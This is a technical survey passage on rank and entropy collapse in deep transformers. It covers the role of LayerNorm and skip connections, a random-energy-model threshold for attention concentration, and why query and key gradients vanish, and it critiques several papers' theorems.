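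A looser upper bound doesn't prove that the tokens converge more slowly, but experiments suggest that they do. Wu and colleagues ran attention-only versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. The distance from identical rows fell exponentially under every mask they tried, but more slowly under the local ones. The locality that slows collapse also means that information needs more layers to cross the sequence.

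### What survives of the case against LayerNorm

Dong and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "plays no role" in collapse. They wrote it as multiplication of the attention output on the right by a diagonal matrix, then absorbed that matrix into the value weights. Their theorem already covered the resulting network.

With tokens as rows, however, multiplying on the right rescales features. LayerNorm rescales each token by its own factor, which is multiplication on the left, as Wu and colleagues point out. For example, it makes the tokens $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$ identical, which no invertible matrix on the right could do.

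Part of the argument survives. Subtracting each token's mean really is multiplication on the right, by a fixed matrix. LayerNorm also can't separate tokens that are already identical. But with the rescaling in its proper place, a single-head network becomes

$$X^{(L)} = D_L A_L \cdots D_1 A_1\, X\, W_1 \cdots W_L,$$

where $D_l$ holds layer $l$'s rescaling factors and $W_l$ is its value matrix. The rows of $D_lA_l$ no longer sum to one, so the theorem about weighted averages doesn't apply. Under mild conditions a long product of positive matrices still approaches rank one, which pulls all the tokens towards a common direction. They can escape only if the value matrices shrink that shared component faster than they shrink the differences.

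Orthogonal value matrices preserve all lengths, so they can't do this. Wu and colleagues prove that tokens still converge exponentially with these matrices when there is LayerNorm but no skip connections. The theorem requires a mask under which every token can reach every other, and linearly independent input tokens, so there can't be more tokens than dimensions. For a causal mask, it is enough that no two input tokens have a negative cosine similarity.

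Their counterexample uses a value matrix that isn't orthogonal. It has two tokens under a causal mask, with zero query and key weights, so the second token averages the two equally. With one choice of their free parameter, the value matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token starts at $(0,1)$ and stays there, while the second starts at $(-0.5,-0.87)$. Their average is $(-0.25, 0.07)$, which the value matrix turns into $(-0.25,-0.43)$. This is the second token's old vector at half the length, so normalisation returns it to its starting position. Without normalisation, the second token's first coordinate halves at every layer and the token converges to the first token's position, $(0,1)$.

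Whether the tokens escape collapse depends on where they start. With the first token at $(0,1)$, the second token moves to $(-0.5,-0.87)$ if it starts on a certain 150-degree arc of the circle, and almost all other starting positions lead to collapse. Wu and colleagues generalise the example to longer sequences. Under a causal mask, some weights give fixed points of every possible rank, and a set of inputs with positive measure never collapses. Like the lower bound for skips, this result applies to specially chosen weights. In their simulations, relatively few inputs ended up at these fixed points.

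They also report that in randomly initialised BERT models, adding LayerNorm to attention alone kept the distance from identical rows well above zero. But they plotted the absolute distance, which without LayerNorm also falls when all the vectors shrink, so the comparison may exaggerate how well LayerNorm keeps tokens apart.

### Rank and distance are different quantities

Cirrincione takes a third position in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, arguing that LayerNorm is exactly neutral. The argument uses affine rank, which is 0 if all tokens coincide, 1 if they lie on a line, 2 if they lie on a plane, and so on. Cirrincione claims that LayerNorm preserves affine rank except in degenerate cases, and that skip connections "generically obstruct" collapse because adding attention's output to a matrix of less than full rank almost always raises its rank.

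Dong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both measure how far the token matrix is from having identical rows, though in different norms, while Cirrincione measures its rank. For example, the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(1,10^{-6})$ have rank 2, but their relative distance from identical rows is only $5\times10^{-7}$. LayerNorm could therefore preserve rank at every layer while the tokens converge, as in Wu and colleagues' theorem. Wu and colleagues also found that in trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, the token matrices kept full rank while the tokens gradually concentrated in a narrow region.

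The affine-rank theorem also fails as stated. The tokens $(1,-1,0)$, $(2,0,-2)$ and $(3,1,-4)$ satisfy all the theorem's conditions and lie on a line. LayerNorm gives them equal lengths, which places them at three different points on a circle, so the affine rank rises from 1 to 2. The proof rules out a fall in affine rank but not a rise. A companion claim about ordinary matrix rank under LayerNorm without a bias does hold.

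The result for skips has a different weakness. It is stated for almost every input of less than full rank, but such inputs already have measure zero, so the statement is empty in the usual sense of "almost every". Fully collapsed inputs are also exceptions to it. Exact rank can't show what the skips contribute, since the output almost always has full rank without them too.

### Pre-LN and Post-LN

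A skip connection keeps a token distinct from the others only to the extent that the token's vector is large relative to what attention adds to it. This ratio stays the same from layer to layer under Post-LN and rises under Pre-LN, where the vectors keep growing.

Rigollet describes tokens at equal angles converging exponentially under Post-LN and much more slowly under Pre-LN. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) extends this contrast to a broad class of query and key weights, but only for tokens that already lie within a narrow cone, in a model with skips, identity value matrices and no MLPs. In this model, Pre-LN tokens grow in proportion to depth, whereas at random initialisation they grow roughly as the square root of depth, so the exact rates may not carry over.

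Wang and colleagues find the same contrast with random weights, where causal attention roughly averages each token with all earlier ones. Let $s$ be the variance of a single token after the value and output weights are applied to it, divided by its variance before. Under Post-LN with their initialisation, $s$ is 1/9 in every layer, while under Pre-LN it falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth. When the similarity between tokens is small but not negligible, each attention layer multiplies it by about $1 + s$. At $s = 1/9$, it would grow about 157-fold over 48 layers. Subtracting the plain average over earlier tokens from the attention matrices of a 48-layer model removed most of the increase, which confirms that averaging is the main cause.

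They then trained 48-layer Post-LN language models with about 180 million parameters. With a peak learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$, the model trained stably for 40,000 steps, but with $8\times10^{-4}$ it collapsed at around step 2,644. These models had skip connections, normalisation and MLPs, so the three together do not rule out collapse. The stable run suggests that the rise in similarity at initialisation isn't enough to make training fail.

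After the collapse, very little gradient reached the early layers. In the collapsing run, the gradients there fell by orders of magnitude within ten steps. On the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by the token's size before normalisation, and under Post-LN this division also applies to the skip path. If that size grows by more than the attention or MLP branch amplifies the gradient, every sub-block shrinks the gradient. A factor of 0.75 per sub-block would leave about 1/100,000 of the gradient after 40 sub-blocks. Under Pre-LN, the skip path carries the gradient back without this division.

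The collapsed models' loss stayed near that of a model that ignores context and predicts tokens by their overall frequency. A network can do no better when every position holds the same vector. Wang and colleagues don't know what triggers the sudden rise in similarity during training.

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that Post-LN models avoid collapse at initialisation if their initial weights are very small or if each branch is divided by the square root of the depth. Dropout also counters collapse, because it zeroes random entries in each token separately, which keeps making the tokens different. With 10% dropout, the correlation between tokens settled below 1. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so it can help only during training.

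### What it costs to preserve rank

Making each branch small relative to its skip has its own drawback. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studies it in networks of MLP blocks with skips but no attention, focusing on the effective rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to one. It is roughly the number of independent changes to the input that still reach the output. Because this is a property of the gradient, it could fall without the network's tokens becoming alike.

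Let $q$ be the size of a branch's Jacobian relative to that of the skip. The skip preserves every direction and the branch loses some, so a larger $q$ loses more rank. At random initialisation, the paths through exactly $k$ of the $L$ branches add up like a random walk, with a total size of about $\sqrt{\tbinom{L}{k}}\,q^k$. With $L=48$ and $q=1$, this total is largest for paths through 24 branches. With $q=1/\sqrt{48}$, the totals for paths through zero, one, two and three branches are about 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and they keep falling for longer paths. The network then keeps its rank, but it behaves more like an ensemble of shallow networks than like a deep network whose layers build on each other.

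The placement of normalisation determines how $q$ changes with depth. Under Post-LN, $q$ stays constant and the effective rank collapses, while under Pre-LN, $q$ falls as the inverse square root of the layer number and the effective rank levels off. Networks with skip connections but no normalisation lost rank as fast as those with Post-LN. A ReLU branch without normalisation scales with its input, so $q$ doesn't fall as the token vectors grow.

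Everett trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a small image classification dataset, over a grid of depths and initial weight scales. Pre-LN networks kept an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained at every setting. Post-LN networks fell towards chance accuracy where the effective rank had dropped to 1–2% of the width. CIFAR-10 is easy even for shallow networks, so the experiment can show whether a network trains, but not whether it benefits from its depth.

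Pre-LN may sacrifice that benefit. It preserves rank partly because its deeper blocks change their input very little, and one can remove individual deep layers from trained Pre-LN language models with little loss of performance. Shrinking the branches explicitly would have a similar effect, yet many of the largest models leave them at full scale. Everett suggests that these models may gain more from the stronger contribution of each layer than they would from preserving rank.

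## When attention becomes uniform and when it becomes one-hot

In a newly initialised transformer, the scale of the query and key weights determines how many tokens each token attends to. Small weights give nearly equal scores, so every token averages over most of the sequence. Large weights push a few scores far above the rest, so every token attends to only a few others. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt calculate the weight scale at which this change happens and how alike the tokens become on either side of it. In their theory, large query and key weights can delay the collapse in a skipless transformer, but they can't keep the tokens distinct.

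### Attention scores as random energies

The calculation uses the random energy model from statistical physics. The model has very many states with random Gaussian energies, and the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. At high temperature, the probability is spread over many states. Below a critical temperature, a few of the lowest-energy states have nearly all of the probability.

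Each row of an attention matrix has the form of a Boltzmann distribution. Each token that the query can attend to is a state, its score is the negative of its energy, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scaling up the query and key weights is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

Suppose every token has squared length $q$ and every pair of tokens has inner product $p$, both divided by the dimension, so the cosine similarity is $p/q$. With random query and key matrices, the scores are roughly Gaussian. Let $\beta$ set the scale of the query-key weights, so that each score has variance $\beta^2 q^2 \log T$. Two scores for the same query have covariance $\beta^2 qp\log T$, because the two keys partly overlap. That shared part raises or lowers the whole row together, and the softmax ignores it. The variance that matters is

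$$\beta^2\, q(q-p)\log T.$$

The factor $\log T$ is there because a longer row has more keys besides the best one. If the spread of the scores stayed fixed while $T$ grew, the combined weight of these other keys would eventually exceed that of the best key. To prevent this, the spread must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is 2.2 for 128 tokens and 3.7 for a million.

To find the threshold, write $b = \beta\sqrt{q(q-p)}$ and count the keys at each score. About $T^{1-a^2/2b^2}$ keys have a score near $a\log T$, and each adds $T^a$ to the softmax's denominator. Their joint contribution is largest at $a=b^2$, where there are about $T^{1-b^2/2}$ keys. If $b<\sqrt2$, this number grows with $T$, so ever more tokens share the attention. If $b>\sqrt2$, it is less than one, which means the row contains no scores that high, and the few highest scores it does contain dominate instead. The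 critical scale is therefore

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}.$$

Attention below the threshold isn't exactly uniform. At $b=1$, about $\sqrt T$ tokens carry most of the weight, which is about 32 out of 1,024. But that number grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, and this is enough to make the tokens alike.

### How many tokens receive attention

Giorlandino and Goldt measure concentration with the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the squared weights in a row:

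$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_j A_{ij}^2.$$

It equals $1/T$ for uniform attention and 1 for one-hot attention, so its inverse estimates how many tokens receive attention. In the limit of long sequences,

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \begin{cases} 0 & \beta\le\beta_c\\[2pt] 1-\beta_c/\beta & \beta>\beta_c.\end{cases}$$

If normalisation has reset the tokens to $q=1$ and their similarity is 0, then $\beta_c=\sqrt2$. At $\beta=2$ the ratio is 0.29, which corresponds to attention spread over about 3.4 tokens. At $\beta=4$ it is 0.65, or about 1.5 tokens. Attention becomes exactly one-hot only as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

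The long tail of small attention weights has little effect on the ratio but a larger effect on the entropy. For $\beta=2$, the random energy model's expected entropy is about 3.0 in the long-sequence limit, the same as for uniform attention over 20 tokens. So the entropy need not be near zero in this regime. The distinguishing feature is that it stops growing with $T$, while its maximum, $\log T$, keeps rising.

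### What attention then does to the tokens

Averaging preserves whatever the tokens have in common. Their differences survive only to the extent that each token concentrates on a few others. If the value weights preserve lengths on average, one attention layer gives

$$q' = p + (q-p)\,\mathrm{IPR}, \qquad p' = p.$$

The inner product $p$ doesn't change because, in a long enough sequence, two different queries almost never share their highest-scoring keys. For tokens with some positive similarity to begin with, the new cosine similarity is therefore

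$$\frac{p'}{q'} = \begin{cases} 1 & \beta\le\beta_c\\[4pt] \dfrac{p}{p+(q-p)(1-\beta_c/\beta)} & \beta>\beta_c.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, a single layer is enough to make the tokens alike. Above it, the tokens remain distinct, which is why Giorlandino and Goldt describe the high-variance regime as preserving the signal, with entropy collapse as the trade-off. Even then, every layer loses part of the signal, and without skip connections these losses accumulate.

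The table shows a stack with normalisation but no skip connections or MLPs. The similarity starts at 0.50, and $\beta=4$ in every layer.

| Layers passed | Similarity | $\beta_c$ for the next layer | Tokens receiving attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9.3 | no limit |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | no limit |

As the tokens become more similar, so do their keys, and telling them apart takes larger weights. $\beta_c$ therefore rises until it exceeds the network's initial $\beta$. Attention is highly concentrated in the first layers of this stack and spread out in the last, although the weights in every layer come from the same distribution.

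In a vanilla transformer's attention layers, $q$ falls as well as $q-p$ because there is no normalisation, so $\beta_c$ rises faster. The similarity goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.92 and then 1, which it reaches one layer sooner than with normalisation.

Starting from less similar tokens only delays collapse. Exactly orthogonal tokens would stay orthogonal in the infinite-length theory, but any positive similarity grows. With $\beta=4$ and normalisation, tokens with an initial similarity of 0.01 collapse after 13 layers. Larger weights also delay collapse, roughly in proportion to $\beta$. At $\beta=100$, tokens with an initial similarity of 0.50 would take about 120 layers to collapse, but each would copy almost everything from one other token.

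Increasing the weight scale alone, even to infinity, can't prevent rank collapse in a skipless stack that starts from independent random queries and keys. If each of 128 tokens copies one token at random, only about 81 of the originals appear in the output, because some are chosen several times and others never. Repeating this with new random choices would leave one token after roughly 250 layers. The infinite-length formula ignores cases where several tokens copy the same one, so if anything it understates the collapse under one-hot attention.

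### Why small weights can still be trainable

Ordinary transformers start deep in the spread-out phase. In the earlier example with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, the scores for 128 tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which corresponds to $\beta\approx0.14$, a tenth of the threshold. Models like this train well, even though in the limit of infinite $T$ their tokens would merge in one layer without a skip, and the gradients of their query weights would vanish.

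The skip connection explains part of this. Suppose each layer adds an attention output with relative strength $a$ to its input. Random value weights make the output and input uncorrelated on average, so under spread-out attention $q-p$ stays the same while $p$ grows by a factor of $1+a^2$. With $a=1$, the ratio of $q-p$ to $p$ halves at every layer and is almost zero after 60 layers. With $a^2=1/60$, the ratio falls only to 37% of its starting value over the same depth, so the similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate the critical skip strength in this phase for the whole transformer block, including normalisation and a ReLU MLP.

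Real sequences are also finite, so when the scores have a small standard deviation $\sigma$, the participation ratio is about $e^{\sigma^2}/T$, not zero. For the GPT-2 example it is 0.0086, so about 116 of the 128 tokens receive attention. As long as the tokens still differ, the gradient that reaches a query scales roughly with the square root of this ratio. Going from 128 tokens to 1,024 therefore shrinks the gradient by a factor of less than three. An optimiser such as Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, can largely compensate for this reduction, but it can't recover a signal that is missing because all the tokens are identical.

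So a model can belong to the phase where query gradients vanish as $T$ grows and still have usable gradients at the length it trains on, because the phase describes a limit that some models are far from reaching. Convergence to the limit is especially slow near the threshold. At $\beta=1$ and zero similarity, the typical participation ratio falls only as about $T^{-0.17}$, ignoring slower factors, so reducing it tenfold would take a sequence several hundred thousand times longer. In practice, the change from spread-out to concentrated attention should be gradual, without a sharp jump at $\beta_c$.

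### The trainability diagram

Giorlandino and Goldt combine the attention formulas with similar ones for the other parts of the block, and follow the similarity through the whole network. This produces a trainability diagram, which separates initialisation settings that lead to rank collapse or entropy collapse from those that should train. They test the predictions on a 60-layer BERT-style model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories in simple language. They compare predicted with measured similarity, examine the test losses from the different regimes, and report that the experiments support the predictions.

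Sixty layers is a demanding test of the theory, because small errors in the similarity at each layer would compound. TinyStories is less demanding and, like CIFAR-10 in Everett's experiments, is a weak test of whether a network benefits from its depth. The diagram describes attention only at initialisation. Training changes the query and key weights, and a model that begins with spread-out attention can drift into entropy collapse, as Zhai and colleagues observed.

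### What earlier theories assumed

Noci and colleagues assumed that attention is uniform at initialisation. Below the threshold, this gives the right answer for long sequences even when the weights are quite uneven, because the participation ratio goes to zero in both cases. But the assumption excludes the phase above the threshold. *Transformers Get Stable* tracks the means and variances of signals through the network, and covers both rank collapse and instability caused by high attention scores.

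Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, allow attention to be uneven, but simplify the softmax. They take the average of its numerator and the average of its denominator separately, then divide one by the other. For tokens with zero similarity and scores of variance $\sigma^2$, their formula implies a participation ratio of

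$$\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\sigma^2}}.$$

Substituting $\sigma^2=\beta^2\log T$ into the formula puts the switch at $\beta=1$ instead of $\sqrt2$ and makes attention jump directly to a single token in the limit. At $\beta=2$, the formula gives one token, while the random energy model gives 3.4.

The discrepancy arises because rare, very large scores dominate the average of an exponential. For 128 tokens at $\beta=1$, the averaged squared weights depend mostly on scores about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one row in a thousand contains such a score, so the averages describe rows that almost never occur. The error is worse for pairs of queries. At a similarity of 0.50 and $\beta=4$, the long-sequence limit of the formula predicts that every query attends only to the same token, so the similarity reaches 1 after one layer instead of 0.67.

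Cowsik and colleagues do state that the approximation requires many tokens and no dominant term in the softmax. It becomes exact when all the tokens are aligned, so their analysis of how quickly tokens approach or leave that state doesn't have this problem. Their formula is also useful for small weights. For GPT-2 small's dimensions, it implies that one attention layer without a skip connection raises the similarity between unrelated tokens from 0 to about 0.91.

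### Large MLP weights as an alternative

MLP weights might keep tokens apart even if query and key weights can't. Cowsik and colleagues include MLPs with the bounded nonlinearity $\tanh$. These MLPs can amplify small differences between tokens when their weights are large. The network is in one of two phases, depending on the balance between attention making tokens more similar and the MLPs making them less similar.

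In one example, the attention and MLP branches each have a strength of $1/\sqrt8$, and the MLP weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$. The tokens collapse onto a line when $\sigma_w$ is below about 2, but settle at equal, non-zero angles, like the corners of a regular simplex, when it is larger. Simulations of 16-layer networks with 256 tokens in 64 dimensions closely matched the predicted lengths and angles. On the boundary between the two phases, the distance from collapse falls as $1/L$ with the number of layers $L$, which is slower than the exponential fall inside the collapsing phase.

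Escaping collapse this way has drawbacks. In the phase where tokens spread out, the network exponentially magnifies tiny differences between nearly identical tokens, and they settle into the same simplex whatever their original arrangement. Cowsik and colleagues also calculate a boundary between vanishing and exploding gradients, which occurs at smaller MLP weights than the boundary for token angles. The two boundaries meet only where the branches are weak relative to the skips. As the branches get stronger, MLP weights large enough to prevent collapse also make the gradients explode.

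Cowsik and colleagues then trained 16-layer vision transformers for 15 epochs on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 categories, varying the branch strength $\alpha$ and the MLP weight scale. For each network they computed two exponents at initialisation, one for the growth of the angles between tokens and one for the growth of gradients. Low test loss required both exponents to be near zero, and the larger of their weighted absolute values predicted the final loss well. The final loss rose with this maximum until the loss reached about 4.6, the value expected from guessing uniformly among the categories.

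They call the two conditions "necessary and sufficient" for a low test loss, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one dataset and one architecture, particularly as they fitted the predictor's weights to the losses. The experiment also never removed the skips. Their strength was $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$, and $\alpha$ went no higher than 0.95, so it never fell below 0.31. The need for two conditions is still informative. A network can have well-separated tokens at initialisation and still train badly because its gradients explode, so preventing rank collapse isn't sufficient.

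Most of this analysis is for attention without a mask. For causal attention, numerical measurements of both exponents show the same qualitative pattern, with the boundaries shifted towards smaller MLP weights and weaker branches.

### The spectrum of the query-key matrix

All of these calculations start from random query and key weights, so the main thing left to adjust is overall scale. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, instead study the eigenvalues of the combined matrix $W_{QK}$. They argue that eigenvalues clustered tightly around a non-zero mean protect against both rank collapse and entropy collapse.

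They replace the softmax with a linear approximation clipped at 0 and 1. A token whose approximate weight reaches either limit no longer contributes to the gradient of $W_{QK}$. They call attention localised when only a few tokens are likely to escape clipping. This property differs from low entropy, so in their account localised attention can have high entropy.

For the data, they model a sequence as a random walk, where each token equals the previous one plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Localisation then depends on the eigenvalues of $W=W_{QK}\Sigma$ through two sums, $\mathrm{tr}(W)$, which adds them up, and $\mathrm{tr}(W^2)$, which adds up their squares. Their variance is

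$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{tr}(W^2)-\mathrm{tr}(W)^2}{d^2}.$$

Attention localises when $\mathrm{tr}(W^2)$ is small but $\mathrm{tr}(W)$ is well away from zero. Let $r=\mathrm{tr}(W)/\sqrt d$. For $r$ above 2, the tokens that contribute lie in a window that starts at the middle of the sequence and covers a fraction $1/r$ of it. For example, at $r=5.12$ the window covers about a fifth of the sequence. If $\mathrm{tr}(W)$ is zero, all tokens contribute about equally, and if $\mathrm{tr}(W^2)$ is too large, none contribute.

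The link to the two failures relies on earlier bounds. Raising $|\mathrm{tr}(W)|$ increases the norm of $W_{QK}$, which loosens Dong and colleagues' upper bound on how far apart the tokens can remain. Lowering $\mathrm{tr}(W^2)$ restrains the norm and so raises Zhai and colleagues' lower bound on attention entropy. Doing both reduces the variance of the eigenvalues. This neatly reconciles two goals that seem to conflict, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. As with local attention masks, a looser upper bound alone doesn't establish slower collapse. The entropy argument also assumes that $|\mathrm{tr}(W_{QK})|$ is at least as large as the spectral norm of $W_{QK}$, which can fail if the matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

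The approximation to the softmax is a bigger problem. Under the random-walk model, the average score rises by $r$ from each position to the next. With those average scores and $r=5.12$, the real softmax would put about 99% of its weight on the last token rather than on a window near the middle. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the random walk is a strong assumption and that their formal analysis mostly concerns one-layer transformers, where collapse over depth can't occur. They also found that regularising the eigenvalues in a small one-layer model raised entropy and improved language modelling, which is some evidence for the entropy half of the argument.

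The mean of the eigenvalues still matters for skipless transformers. The random energy calculation assumes independent random query and key matrices, which give eigenvalues centred on zero, so it doesn't cover matrices with a large mean eigenvalue. In the extreme case, $W_{QK}$ is a positive multiple of the identity, and each token scores highest with itself if all token vectors have equal length. With 128 equally similar tokens, each token puts half its attention on itself when its score with itself is about 4.8 higher than its score with each other token. A larger gap brings the attention matrix close to the identity.

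## Why degenerate attention stops a network from learning

Gradient descent often can't correct attention that is degenerate at initialisation, because the gradients for the query and key weights vanish both when attention is one-hot and when the tokens are identical.

### The gradient through one softmax row

Take one query with scores $s_1,\ldots,s_T$ and attention weights $a_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Raising $s_j$ increases the numerator of $a_j$ and the denominator of every weight, so

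$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Written as a matrix, this is $\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top$. For three tokens with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, it equals

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2\\ -2 & 3 & -1\\ -2 & -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

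The query's output is the weighted average $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Multiplying the matrix by the values gives the effect of one score on that output:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o).$$

Raising a token's score moves the output towards that token's value. The output moves only slightly if the token has little weight or if its value is already close to the average. The table shows both cases, using a single number for each token's value.

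| Attention weights | Values | Output | Effect of each score on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4, 0, 2 | 2.5 | 0.75, −0.625, −0.125 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 4, 0, 2 | 3.94 | 0.059, −0.039, −0.019 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.02, 1.98, 2 | 2.005 | 0.0075, −0.00625, −0.00125 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one-hot attention, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a)-aa^\top$ is zero. When all tokens have the same value vector, the matrix doesn't shrink, but shifting weight between tokens can't change the weighted average of those vectors.

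Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Since $s_j = q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, the gradient for the query is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_j a_j\,\big[g\cdot(v_j - o)\big]\,k_j.$$

This is a weighted covariance between keys and values, applied to $g$. It is therefore zero unless the query attends to tokens whose keys and values both differ. The gradient for $W^Q$ is the sum of these terms over all queries, each multiplied by the query's token, and the gradient for $W^K$ has a similar form.

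Even before attention is exactly one-hot, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap between scores widens. With two tokens, the softmax derivative $a_1a_2$ is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about $4.5\times10^{-5}$ when they differ by 10. In the 60-layer experiments of *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, models that started in rank collapse or entropy collapse failed to train.

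### Gradients as the tokens become alike

Noci and colleagues prove that the query and key gradients of a whole layer are zero if all its tokens are identical. Their proof assumes uniform attention, which holds automatically in this case because identical tokens have identical keys and so get the same score from every query. They also suggest that a token matrix of rank 1 is enough, which is slightly too strong. The tokens $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$ form such a matrix but have different keys and values.

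They also calculate the gradients before collapse is complete. Suppose the tokens' entries have variance $\sigma_x^2$ and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$. For uniform attention with output $S$ and standard initial weights, the expected squared sizes of the derivatives are

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^V}\right\rVert_F^2 = \sigma_x^2 d^2\big(1+\rho(T-1)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^Q}\right\rVert_F^2 = \sigma_x^6\,\frac{T-1}{T}(1-\rho)^2 d(T+d).$$

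With 128 tokens in 768 dimensions, the two derivatives are about equally large at $\rho=0$. The value derivative is about 100 times as large as the other at $\rho=0.9$, and about 1,000 times as large at $\rho=0.99$. A nearly collapsed network can therefore keep changing what its tokens pass on, but it hardly learns where to attend.

Token size matters too, because the query derivative scales with $\sigma_x^3$ while the value derivative scales only with $\sigma_x$. If each of ten blocks halves the variance, as can happen without skips or normalisation, the value derivative in the next layer falls 32-fold and the query derivative about 33,000-fold. Normalisation prevents this imbalance whether or not it stops the tokens from becoming similar.

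The first layers, where the tokens still differ, might learn enough to restore the differences in later layers, but this seems to get harder with depth. When Noci and colleagues trained Post-LN transformers of increasing depth with Adam on German-to-English translation, the deeper models began with more similar tokens and had more trouble escaping that state.

### Skip connections need smaller branches

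Those translation models had skip connections, and to explain why these were not enough, Noci and colleagues analyse a network with skips but no normalisation, assuming uniform attention and linear MLPs. As in the earlier calculation for spread-out attention, the attention branches enlarge the component the tokens share but not the differences between them. If $\alpha$ multiplies every attention and MLP branch, each block multiplies the expected squared length of the mean token by $(1+\alpha^2)^2$. For any fixed $\alpha$ above zero, the correlation between tokens approaches 1 as depth increases.

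Setting $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$ in a network of $L$ blocks prevents this. Suppose 128 tokens start with a correlation of 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, the correlation reaches 0.998 after 12 blocks, whereas with the scaling it reaches about 0.24 in the limit of infinite depth. The scaling also limits how much the tokens grow. Over 12 blocks, the squared length of the mean token grows about 17-million-fold with $\alpha=1$ and less than eightfold with $\alpha=1/\sqrt{12}$.

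Noci and colleagues left normalisation out of the theory because Dong and colleagues had concluded that it doesn't affect collapse. Wu and colleagues later corrected that argument. When Noci and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation, neither Pre-LN nor Post-LN changed the correlations much with the scaled branches, but Pre-LN slowed their rise when the branches were unscaled.

Their main training test was again German-to-English translation, with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder. They removed all normalisation, scaled the branches, and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks Adam's rescaling of gradients. In one version they also multiplied the attention scores by a constant to enlarge the query and key gradients. They averaged results over five runs and reported them in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0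 to 100.

| Model | Optimiser | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | SGD | 31.36 |
| No normalisation, scaled branches | SGD | 32.79 |
| No normalisation, scaled branches, larger scores | SGD | 35.69 |
| Post-LN | Adam | 35.39 |
| Pre-LN | Adam | 35.10 |

About two-thirds of the improvement over Post-LN with SGD came from enlarging the scores. This network therefore needed larger query and key gradients as well as distinct tokens. Adam does much of this rescaling automatically, which may be why the gradient imbalance gets little notice in ordinary training.

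### The gap in the attention spectrum

*Mind the Gap*, by Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, argues that assuming uniform attention builds in the collapse it should explain, and analyses random softmax attention instead. For $T$ orthonormal tokens, the largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1 as $T$ grows, and the second-largest is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ depends only on the scale of the query and key weights. As a rough illustration, scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier GPT-2 example, give $\sigma\approx0.31$, so with 128 tokens the second singular value is about 0.05. The layer then preserves the tokens' average and shrinks their differences from it at least 18-fold.

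Nait Saada and colleagues call the result "rank collapse in width", because a single layer produces it when the sequence is long enough. They measure it with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the kernel matrix (the table of inner products between all pairs of tokens), the stable rank tends to 1.

They describe this as tokens converging to a single point, which doesn't follow. In their model, the cosine similarity between two output tokens tends to $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. This is again 0.91 for the GPT-2 example, but only about 0.37 if the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Even at 0.37, the kernel matrix of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions would have a stable rank of about 1.01, because the modest component the tokens share points the same way in all of them, while their remaining components spread over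 many directions.

Their correction subtracts the uniform matrix from the attention matrix:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \frac{1}{T}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The correction is equivalent to subtracting the mean token from each token's attention output. It removes the largest singular value, and the stable rank of the kernel matrix then grows in proportion to $T$. In randomly initialised networks, the correction worked with skips, normalisation or both. It slowed the loss of stable rank with depth but didn't stop it. The loss continued even with every attention matrix replaced by the identity, so multiplying by random value matrices must cause some of it.

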